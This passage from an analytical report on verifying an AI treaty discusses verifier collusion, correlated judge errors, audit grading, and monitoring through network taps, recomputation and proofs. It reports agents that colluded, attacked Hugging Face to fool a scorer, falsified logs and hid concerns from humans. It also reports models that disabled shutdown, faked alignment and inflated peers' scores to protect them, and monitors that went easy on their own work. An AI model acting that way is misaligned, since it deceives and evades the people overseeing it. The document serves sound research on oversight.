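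Verifiers built by rival states face the most obstacles to colluding. They are trained differently, each government wants its own verifier to catch the other side cheating, and they don't need to be directly connected. But they would still read the same files, perhaps for years, and might share an interest that neither government has, such as avoiding replacement. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the treaty AI Consensus-1 comes out of a bargain between the rival states' AIs. The best real-world evidence concerns copies of one model.

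### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a target program through one specified flaw. The designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible. Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system.

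METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. The first request for help appeared on the main message board late on 8 July, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These attackers mainly hoped to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

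Several of the conditions that make cooperation easier were present. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood very short messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. They all had the same goal, which was to fool the scorer. Contact also mattered. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

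Self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had some training in collaboration, which could partly explain this.

For a treaty, the most worrying finding is that no agent told a human about its concerns. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. The agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. The agents could also restrain one another. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked machine, another vetoed the plan, and the first agent dropped it.

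These agents were hacking with some safeguards switched off, and most were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident therefore gives little idea of how often treaty verifiers would collude. It is stronger evidence against trusting untested isolation, because OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart but they found several ways to communicate.

METR's investigation also faced the same problem as the secretariat. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second Sol agent review the case,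 and the second agent's review suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. METR did not catch Sol lying but cannot rule out that it misled the investigators.

### Shielding other models, and going easy on oneself

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tests whether a model will protect another model when nobody has given it that goal. Researchers found this tendency in experiments this year, and one name they have suggested for it is *AI solidarity*. In one scenario, described by Toback (2026) in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, a fictional company orders Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI.

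Every model in the study, including American models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and Chinese models from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, showed some protective behaviour. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be aligned and copied another model's weights elsewhere. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also lists inflating another model's score, which is the behaviour closest to a verifier falsely reporting no violations.

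The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Neither explanation requires a plan against people. The behaviour became more common when the models knew that other models existed in the scenario.

A treaty inspection differs from these scenarios because a verifier does not usually decide whether another AI gets shut down. The verifier might still infer that reporting a violation would end a training run or lead to a model's deletion. It might help to ask the verifier only whether the code matches the declaration, without mentioning the consequences. Models from both countries behave this way, but that does not establish that an American verifier would protect a Chinese model.

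A verifier can also be too lenient without meaning to protect anyone. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same action in a fresh conversation and in one where the action appeared as the model's own earlier work. In one coding test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe change when it appeared as the monitor's own work. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

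Telling a model that the work came from the same model did not by itself cause this leniency. A simple remedy is therefore to start each review in a new session and never ask a verifier to approve a summary it has just written. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was strongest when models judged work they had just produced themselves, so a secretariat that tested its verifier only on prepared examples could overestimate how well the verifier checks its own work.

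### Nine judges who make the same mistakes

Verifiers that never communicate can still miss the same violation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Kohli gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

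A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on roughly 0.02 per cent.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

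n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. Kohli measured 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6. Cleverer ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

People disagree about ambiguous sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be matters of opinion. But when Kohli kept only the pairs on which at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task with fixed correct answers, it was worth 2.0. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

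Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), OpenAI's GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and the French Mistral Large 3 with the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Two OpenAI models had a correlation of only 0.44. At the other extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.16. Governments would therefore do better to measure the correlation between particular models than to rely on their having different makers.

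Kohli tested models that are no longer the newest, and the tasks were short classifications. Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ in code review, which is much closer to a verifier's job.

### What a second clean report adds

If there is a 20 per cent chance that a verifier always reports "clean", a clean report from it can divide the odds of a violation by at most 5. Suppose the secretariat adds a second verifier with the same 20 per cent chance, and assume for simplicity that an honest verifier misses nothing. Both verifiers will then pass a real violation only if both always report "clean".

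Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for such joint failures. When both verifiers have the same chance q, it becomes

P(both always report "clean") = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two verifiers being of this kind. Two clean reports can divide the odds of a violation by at most 1 over this probability.

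| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both always report "clean" | Limit on dividing the odds | Lowest chance of a violation, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 25 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | about 8 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 2.2% |

If the two chances are independent, the second verifier raises the limit from 5 to 25. A correlation of 0.5 removes most of that gain, and with full correlation the second verifier adds nothing. Honest verifiers also miss violations, and Kohli's results suggest they would often miss the same ones, so the real limits would be lower.

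Adding more verifiers may not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering in which some faults disable every verifier at once and others affect verifiers separately. With q at 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a fault that disables every verifier is about 11 per cent, so even an unlimited number of verifiers could not reduce the odds by more than a factor of 9. They acknowledge that this is the most pessimistic model that fits a given correlation between pairs of verifiers. In a model where the risk varies more smoothly from case to case, three verifiers could reduce the odds by a factor of up to about 11, and more verifiers could reduce them further.

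Nobody knows ρ for real verifiers. Kohli's value of 0.391 describes mistakes shared by honest judges. Verifiers that have been sabotaged or have formed hidden aims might be more or less correlated than that.

### If each state brings its own verifier

To lower the correlation between verifiers, the United States and China could each supply one. A saboteur would then have to corrupt two models in two countries, and a training fault specific to one company would affect only one of the models.

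But the two verifiers would not be equally trustworthy. If Beijing is hiding a run, it has a strong reason to make its own verifier report "clean". If the Chinese verifier is certain to pass the violation and the American one still has a 20 per cent chance of passing it, the chance that both pass it is 20 per cent, and the limit is back to 5. When Washington suspects the Chinese government, it should therefore ignore the Chinese verifier's clean report and count only the American one. Beijing should likewise count only the Chinese verifier's report when American laboratories file.

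A Chinese verifier's alarm about a Chinese laboratory would be easier to believe, since Beijing has little reason to invent one. The second verifier would also help if the laboratory's AI agents had hidden the run from their own government, because both governments would want the truth. An American and a Chinese verifier together would then protect both governments better than either verifier alone.

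Even so, developers in rival countries may train their models on much of the same public text and reward similar kinds of answers. A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation. If a Chinese company had done this with an American model, its verifier might inherit some of that model's blind spots. The high correlation between Mistral's and DeepSeek's models shows that developers in different countries can produce judges that err together, but it doesn't show why.

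The verifiers would also depend on the same records. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. If a laboratory's agents falsified their records thoroughly, an American and a Chinese verifier would read the same false log and could both report no violations, even if they had been trained very differently.

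### When the verifiers disagree

Suppose the American verifier reports that the two firms share training code, and the Chinese verifier finds nothing. The secretariat can ask the American verifier to name the files, then have people compare them, which is far less work than reading several million log entries. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly want auditors to repeat the important checks with a different model and treat any divergence as a finding. Each verifier should submit its report before it sees the other's, so that neither can base its answer on the other's.

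A single alarm should be enough to make somebody look, because people can often check an alarm much more easily than a clean report. If one of three verifiers reports the shared code and the other two report "clean", a majority vote would discard the alarm.

The drawback of using several verifiers is more false alarms. If each verifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent cases, at least one of two independent verifiers will flag about 4 per cent, or 36 cases out of 900 instead of 18. The secretariat could easily handle the extra alarms if the first step were for an official to read a few files, but if every alarm sent foreign inspectors into a laboratory, the agreement might not last long.

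Disagreement between verifiers also helps identify the hard cases. Kohli's panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1 per cent when it was not. Officials should therefore look at disagreements first, but they should also check some cases where the verifiers agree, because 9.1 per cent of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### Grading independence

Negotiators would have to judge whether a verifier was independent enough without knowing ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

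- Who controls the auditor? Self-review gets 0. An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access, gets 3.
- What AI components do the auditor and the audited system share? The same model, tools and safeguards get 0, and a different model family, maker and set of tools get 2. A grade of 3 requires that they share no trained component at all.
- Who could have altered the evidence? An AI's own account gets 0, and logs that the operator can rewrite get 1. Records get 2 if an outside witness would expose later changes, and 3 if they also come from sealed hardware that prevents the operator from inventing them in the first place.

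An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An inspector appointed by a regulator would get 0 if she used the audited company's own model and relied on that model's account of itself.

An American verifier examining the Chinese laboratory's agents would probably score 3 for control. It could score 2 for components because the verifier and the agents have different makers, but the rules limit that score to 1 if either side withholds how its model was built. If the laboratory can rewrite its logs, the evidence also scores 1, and so does the audit overall. Using a more capable verifier would not raise the audit's score. For the audit to score 2, both sides would have to disclose where their models came from, and the laboratory would have to let an outside witness secure its logs.

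For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander would rather add a fixed program than another AI, because AIs from different makers still make correlated errors. But fixed programs can share faults too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

A tamper-proof record of only half of the second firm's files would get a high grade for evidence, but it could still mislead Washington because the audit was incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading was completed, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

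The paper also applies its model to different kinds of audit, using assumed values instead of measurements. In the model, an audit by an internal team using a second AI from the same family as the audited one catches and reports 5.9 per cent of the missed faults that it could in principle have seen. Other plausible assumptions give 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.

The overall grade can rank audits wrongly. In the same model, an internal team with a very different AI system and sealed records gets an overall grade of 1 but catches 51.6 per cent of the faults it is worst at finding. An audit with 2 on every question gets a higher grade but catches 45.8 per cent. A treaty should therefore require all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend. The grade for components will still depend on honest disclosure, and a state that had secretly distilled its verifier from its rival's model would have a reason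 to lie.

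## Which findings can people check without trusting the AI?

People can confirm some of an AI verifier's findings even if nobody trusts it. If it reports that the two Chinese firms are sharing a training run and names the matching files, an engineer can open those files and compare them. But to confirm a report that the firms are unconnected, she would have to read everything both firms submitted.

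### Accusations can come with evidence

An accusation says that a violation exists, so a single example can support it. A clean report says that the records contain no violation anywhere, and no single example can support that. People can check an accusation without knowing how the AI arrived at it, provided that the AI attaches the right kind of evidence:

- A log entry. An official reads the entry and the ones around it. The activity may turn out to be innocent, and someone has to establish that the entry is genuine.
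- A mismatched fingerprint. The laboratory hands over the hash of its training code before the run starts. If the code it later shows to inspectors gives a different hash, somebody has changed the code. Either government can confirm this in seconds with a simple program, although the program won't reveal who made the change or why.
- Coordinates. If the AI claims to have found a hidden data centre, the United States can photograph the place or ask to visit it. A long wait for permission may give the owner time to clear out the building.
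- A formal proof. This is a mathematical argument with enough detail for a small program to check every step. Finding one may take a powerful AI, but checking it does not. The proof establishes only the exact statement it sets out to prove, so people still have to read that statement carefully.

Simple programs can find some violations as well as confirm them. If both firms filed hashes of all their files, a program could look for hashes on both lists. After officials excluded public software, any remaining match would need an explanation. Finding no match would be very weak evidence of compliance, because changing one character in a file changes its hash.

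The secretariat could refuse to act on any accusation that came without evidence, which would make it much harder for a verifier to invent violations. But this rule wouldn't stop a verifier from failing to report real ones. To get some assurance about what the AI left out, the two governments need a check in which the AI doesn't choose what they see, such as inspecting records drawn at random.

### Record everything, then check a sample

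Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how hostile states could do this. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, presents the design as a working draft and invites specialists to point out mistakes. The main idea is to separate recording evidence from interpreting it. Very simple devices record everything without interpreting it, and more complex computers later analyze a small random sample.

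Take the 20,000 chips that, according to the Chinese operator, serve chatbot customers. The check would go roughly like this:

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that each group of chips can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. A group might contain a few hundred chips.
2. A network tap copies everything that passes through the cable and computes a hash of each batch of data. It cannot tell whether a batch belongs to a chatbot's answer, a file or an engineer's login.
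3. The hashes go to both governments at once. China compares them with its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. China also keeps the underlying records and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic was. It can no longer change the records unnoticed, because the United States holds their hashes.
4. At some later time, the United States picks hashes at random. China could not have known which ones it would pick.
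5. China delivers the records behind those hashes to an isolated cluster inside its own data centre. Computers there check the records against the hashes and the manifest, then run the declared computation again.
6. A small program compares the new result with the recorded one.
7. Further software checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
8. Both governments receive the same short result. If everything is in order, it might contain nothing but the hashes that the United States asked about. If not, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious records, so that the United States knows which ones to dispute without having read them.

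An AI might help decide whether the work was allowed. The steps before that decision are copying, hashing, recomputation and comparison, all of which both governments can repeat.

Failed checks can mean different things. If China cannot produce a record, or produces one that does not match its hash, it has simply failed the check. If recomputation gives a different answer, China may have lied about the work, but it may also have recorded a setting incorrectly or had a technical fault.

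Exact recomputation is difficult because AI chips round numbers after every step, so the order of the steps affects the answer. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,001. A large model does billions of such sums, and their order can depend on how many customers' requests the chip handled at once. Cankaya argues that exact recomputation is possible if the laboratory records the type of chip, the model's weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips and the number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the number of requests, a single whole number, changes during normal service.

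If China has to keep the records for years, the parties could also check them again with a newer or quite different AI. A check in 2029 might catch something that an AI overlooked in 2027. Cankaya points out that a cheater would then have to guess which tricks future software would miss. Rechecking is one of the few protections against a sandbagging verifier that work even if nobody detects the sandbagging. The records never leave the Chinese data centre and only results in the agreed form come out, so Washington would not gain a growing archive of secrets.

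### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Earlier proposals often assumed the two states could build a chip they both trusted. Cankaya recommends dropping that assumption. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any component, and the change was barely detectable even with an electron microscope. Arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

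In the proposed design, each state relies on its own computers and watches the other's. The isolated cluster contains at least three small sets of machines, including one each from China, the United States and a third party, with different suppliers and software. Every set receives the same records, and no result leaves the cluster unless all the sets produce the same one. If the Chinese machines passed everything, their output would not match that of the American machines when there was a violation. If the American machines output a piece of China's code in place of the result, the Chinese machines' output would differ and nothing would leave. Any mismatch leads to an investigation.

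A machine could still leak information by disagreeing on purpose, since each blocked result carries one bit. The parties would therefore agree in advance on how many blocked results they will tolerate.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya addresses this by having a small trusted computer send the powerful chip only the inputs and withhold the recorded answer. A corrupted chip then can't copy the answer and can match it only by doing the computation.

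The two states must share some parts, but these are simple enough to examine. For instance, they can copy a signal with a splitter made from two fused glass fibres, which either side can put under a microscope. Other shared parts let light through in only one direction. If an inspector doubts any shared part, guards can replace it and send the original to a laboratory.

China might still worry that the American-built tap hides a message in the brightness or timing of its light pulses. To destroy any such message, Chinese equipment would convert the light into an electrical signal and back, with random delays. The Americans might then worry that the Chinese equipment alters the hashes, so a splitter would return a copy to the tap for comparison. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap built on the same principle, in which processors treat one another as untrusted and check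 each other's hashes.

This design requires trust in guards, cables and cameras instead of trust in chips. Cankaya does not expect seals to withstand tampering by a capable state soon, so people or sensors would have to watch the equipment for as long as it operates. A treaty that sent no inspectors into data centres could not use the design.

### How many records are enough?

The formula for the inference classifier also works for random samples. If a fraction p of all records involves a violation and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

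1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records violate the agreement, a check of one random record has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. The chance that 300 such checks all find nothing is 4.9 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. If a smaller fraction p of the records violate the agreement, the same chance of catching one requires roughly 3/p checks.

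| Share of records that violate the agreement | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Three hundred samples work almost as well for checking a billion records as for a million, which is why a small cluster can check a large data centre.

Sampling is a poor way to find one forbidden conversation, however, and even a small percentage of forbidden requests can be a lot of activity. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.01 per cent were forbidden, that would be 1.7 million a day, enough to plan many cyberattacks.

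Sampling chip time is a good way to find a large training run. With the chips from the earlier example, a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 of the 200,000 chips (16 per cent) for 90 days. If inspectors sampled moments of chip time and demanded an explanation for each, 18 samples would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching the run at least once. If the run were spread over a year, it would occupy only 4 per cent of the chips, and inspectors would need about 75 samples for the same chance. This method suits a compute threshold because nobody can cross the threshold with a tiny share of the chips.

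These figures assume that the checker recognises every violation in the sample. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching a 1 per cent violation with 300 samples falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and inspectors need about 600 samples to get back to 95 per cent. Random sampling stops an AI from choosing which records are checked, but if the AI also does the checking and always reports "clean", no number of samples will help.

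Technical faults cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If faults spoil one comparison in 10,000, then 30,000 samples will produce about three mismatches even if China complies. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheater blame violations on technical faults. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual rate of faults before the system goes live, and to agree on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice.

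Repeating random checks makes them more likely to catch cheating, whereas repeating an inspection by an AI that always reports "clean" does not. *Fides*, an open-source program for trying out verification systems, simulates a device that slips one secret training step into each period of ordinary work. Random checks catch it about 46 per cent of the time in one period and more than 99.7 per cent of the time over ten. The program only imitates the activity of real chips, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic of repeated checks and do not predict how a real system would perform.

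A government also has more to lose than a random hacker. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who wants to cheat but badly wants to avoid being caught. Such a state will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds its expected gain, so inspectors don't need to stop every violation. But a state that thought secret AI would give it a permanent advantage might accept a very high chance of detection.

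### What recomputation can settle

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that a laboratory could prove, for example, that its chips are only running models and not training them, that it is using a model that has passed certain tests, or that its training follows an agreed set of code and data.

People can almost completely settle which model ran by recomputing its answer. If the approved model gives exactly the recorded answer to the customer's question, another model is very unlikely to have produced it. Checking whether that model is on a list requires no judgement.

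Checking whether the chips were running models or training them takes a little more work. A group of chips that secretly trained a model at night might leave no trace in its customers' conversations. Rerunning those conversations shows roughly how busy the chips must have been, so inspectors can look for hours that the declared work does not explain. Inspectors can also fill a machine's spare memory with random numbers and demand some of them back within microseconds. A machine that kept a secret model in that space could not return them in time. Cankaya expects filling the working memory of a whole group of chips to take tens of minutes, and filling its disks to take hours.

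Even then, one group could not do much in secret. A group of 300 chips working alone for 90 days would perform about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. To do more, it would have to exchange results with other groups, and those results would pass through the taps.

Training and running a model overlap, because developers train models partly by having them answer enormous numbers of practice questions. Recomputation would confirm each answer as ordinary use of a finished model, but it would not show whether the laboratory was serving customers or collecting material to train a successor somewhere else.

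People, or an AI, still have to judge purpose. Suppose a laboratory trains a small model to deceive its users and declares this as research on detecting deception. Recomputation could prove that the experiment ran as described, but not that the researchers wanted to catch deceptive models rather than build better ones, since both projects might begin with the same code. Similarly, a request to find weaknesses in a power company's software might come from the company or from someone planning to attack it.

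For such questions, Cankaya would let AI inspectors read the sampled records inside the isolated cluster. One existing prototype, built on a Claude model, outputs a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind the verdict. People can check those signals when the inspector reports a violation. When it reports none, the governments again have to ask how often it would miss one.

A treaty can be worded to need fewer of these judgements. If it bans using AI for offensive hacking, someone has to interpret every conversation in the sample. If it instead allows laboratories to run only models on an approved list, officials make the hard decision once for each model, when they consider adding it. They could take weeks to decide and consult people as well as AIs. A small program can then check whether the models being run are on the list. This rule is cruder, since an approved model can still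 help a hacker, and Cankaya regards approved models doing forbidden work as the hardest violation to catch. Both rules might be worth having, as long as governments know that the approved list is the one they can check for themselves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

China might object to the isolated cluster because American machines inside it read Chinese records, however carefully everyone guards the exits. A zero-knowledge proof would remove those machines. It is a piece of mathematics that convinces the reader that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For an AI model, the statement takes the form

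C(x, w) = y

Here C is a computation that both sides know, such as the steps of a certain type of model. Both sides also know the input x and the output y, but w is secret and is usually the model's weights. The laboratory proves that it knows some w that makes the equation true. If it published a hash of its weights beforehand, it can also prove that w matches the hash. The American side checks the proof on its own computers in Washington without seeing the weights.

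Such proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites one system, ZKML, that took about an hour to prove a single run of a model with 81 million parameters, using 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. A more recent system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had processed 2,048 tokens. The processing itself probably takes less than a second, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long.

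Many discussions of verification dismiss the technique for that reason, but Cankaya replies that nobody has to prove every answer. If each proof takes 803 seconds, one chip produces about 108 a day, and 100 chips produce about 11,000. If the United States chose 11,000 requests at random each day and every proof succeeded, it could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's work broke the rules. For a company with 200,000 chips, setting aside 100 of them uses 0.05 per cent of its computing power.

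Today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. In zkLLM's tests, the computation required grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times as large would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, or 0.5 per cent of the company's fleet. No one has shown that this pattern continues for models that large, and the estimate treats each request as a single pass over its whole text, although a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time.

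Zero-knowledge proofs may face bigger obstacles than the computation they require. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so a proof covers a simplified version of the model, whose output can differ slightly from the real model's. Reproducing the chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an unsolved problem. Most current systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a lab may want to keep secret. Programmers can also make mistakes when they translate a model into mathematics, which could let a false statement pass. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a second plan, to replace the isolated cluster if the technology matures.

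*Fides* includes a technique that proves a particular forbidden operation is absent from a record. It caught the simulated cheater in all 20 trials, while random sampling caught the cheater less than half the time in a single period. The technique can show only whether listed items appear in the record. It also depends on a secret number generated at the start. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, so two rival governments would have to generate the number together.

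### Smuggling data past the taps

The taps only help if data cannot get in or out some other way. A laboratory could try to send data by radio, by sound or through small changes in the current on a power line. Cankaya thinks that filters and jamming could keep such channels below a few kilobits a second, and that trying to eliminate them is not worthwhile. At one kilobit a second, sending the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 200 years. But a page of text would take about 20 seconds, so a short instruction or a useful idea could still get through.

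This much leakage is acceptable around the 20,000 chips, where the aim is to stop China from running a large secret project. The isolated cluster needs much stricter protection, because American machines there handle Chinese secrets and leaking a few bits might matter. Such protection is practical because the cluster may be as small as three racks.

Ordinary traffic is also hard to check. Engineers log in to the machines, software moves files around, and much of what passes through a tap has nothing to do with answering customers. Inspectors cannot recompute what an engineer types, and any traffic left unexplained could carry hidden messages. Cankaya would like nearly all outgoing traffic to have an explanation that somebody can reproduce, but lists whether this is feasible as an open question.

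An attacker could also buy the same equipment and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably. Cankaya concedes this, but replies that the attacker would have to defeat every layer at once, each time, and keep the captured equipment producing believable hashes, because the other side would notice if the hashes stopped. This argument is reasonable, but the design so far exists only on paper.

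Parts of that design use ordinary technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network, and telephone companies use taps to carry out court-ordered surveillance. Unlike those companies, the designers of a monitoring system for an international agreement have to assume that a foreign intelligence service built half of the equipment. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost under 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1 per cent, and to install the system within weeks or months.

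### Plan A, and how much of it exists

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan that depends on this kind of checking. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A delay that long requires each country to know what the other's chips are doing. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan seeks declarations and retrofits covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Network taps and recomputation would check what the chips do. The retrofits would let data centres run finished models but not train new ones.

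Limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data would hinder training while still letting the chips answer customers. An answer is a small amount of text, but chips training a model together have to keep sending one another updates to all its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, an update is a terabyte. Sending it would take about 28 hours over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, and chips in ordinary training exchange updates every few seconds. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a minimal version that researchers at MIRI built and tried on real hardware. The limit works without an AI interpreting anything, and it reveals no secrets. Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller updates. If they compressed each update a hundredfold, sending one would take 17 minutes.

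Amodo Design, which is building prototypes for this approach, has graded the engineering work it requires. *Fides* reports Amodo's grades for 17 workstreams, of which 4 are active, 6 have not started, 7 are not on track and 1 is uncertain. These counts add up to 18, but *Fides* names only 17 workstreams, so one count must be too high by one. At most 4 of the 17 are active, and 12 or 13 have not started or are not on track.

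Work is under way on methods for recomputation and ways to cope with rounding differences. Work has not started on new kinds of taps or on making a whole software system reproducible. Protecting the recomputation servers, blocking hidden channels and keeping the verification reports honest are behind. Wiping the monitored chips' memory, so that they cannot build up a secret model between checks, is uncertain. The mathematics of checking samples is therefore further along than the physical protection that makes the samples worth checking. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the group's own list of further work, says that parts of the retrofit are in progress and that more needs doing.

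Friedman objects that the system would still require the two countries to trust the original declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and whoever settles disputes. Cankaya's cross-checks answer only part of this objection, because each side can rely on its own hardware. A tap on a declared data centre reveals nothing about an undeclared one, a problem that Cankaya considers very important but leaves out of the design.

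Undeclared chips could matter even if the plan reached its goal of accounting for about 99 per cent of chips. Out of every 10 million chips like those in the Chinese laboratory's declared run, 100,000 would be missing, twice as many as that run uses. A cheater would have to power them and either gather them in one place or connect them secretly, which satellites or informants might notice. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that once AI did most of the research, a developer with a tenth of the computing power for it would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 8 times. A small hidden project would therefore fall behind a large open one, but it might overtake rivals who had agreed to stop advancing.

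Two test systems should show how much of this works on real equipment. Amodo Design is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using a method that tolerates small rounding differences. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

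Both the taps and the proofs are also further along for running models than for training them. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve customers, and their faster connections are harder and more expensive to tap. Cankaya, in a reply to a reader of the paper's version on the forum LessWrong, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, suggests checking finished models in use first and relying on audits of newly trained ones until the checks on training are ready. Under the US-China agreement, inspectors could then test the operator's account of the 20,000 chatbot chips fairly soon. For the declared training run on 50,000 chips, they would still depend on power readings, interviews and an examination of the finished model.

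## How could both sides test the verifier AI itself?

Recomputation can show that a Chinese laboratory ran the training code it declared, but someone still has to judge what the code is for. If the United States and China leave some of those judgements to a verifier AI, each government will want to examine the AI first, and how much each can inspect depends on who supplies the model.

### Who supplies the model?

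For a run in a Chinese laboratory, the two governments have five main options:

- The United States supplies the model. China would fear that it leaks code or exaggerates what it finds. China can limit leaks by guarding the computers and letting out only a few fixed answers, and it can demand evidence for every accusation.
- China supplies the model. The United States would fear that it passes Chinese violations. If China hands over the weights, American engineers can test a copy at home for as long as they like. Otherwise they can run only the tests that China allows.
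- The two build it together. Each would fear that the other's engineers slipped in training examples that teach the model to overlook something. Both can keep a full record of the training and rerun parts of it. But building a capable verifier together also means teaching a rival how to build a capable model.
- A third party supplies it. Each would fear that the other had bribed or hacked the supplier. They can inspect the supplier's premises and training records, but few other countries could train a good enough model.
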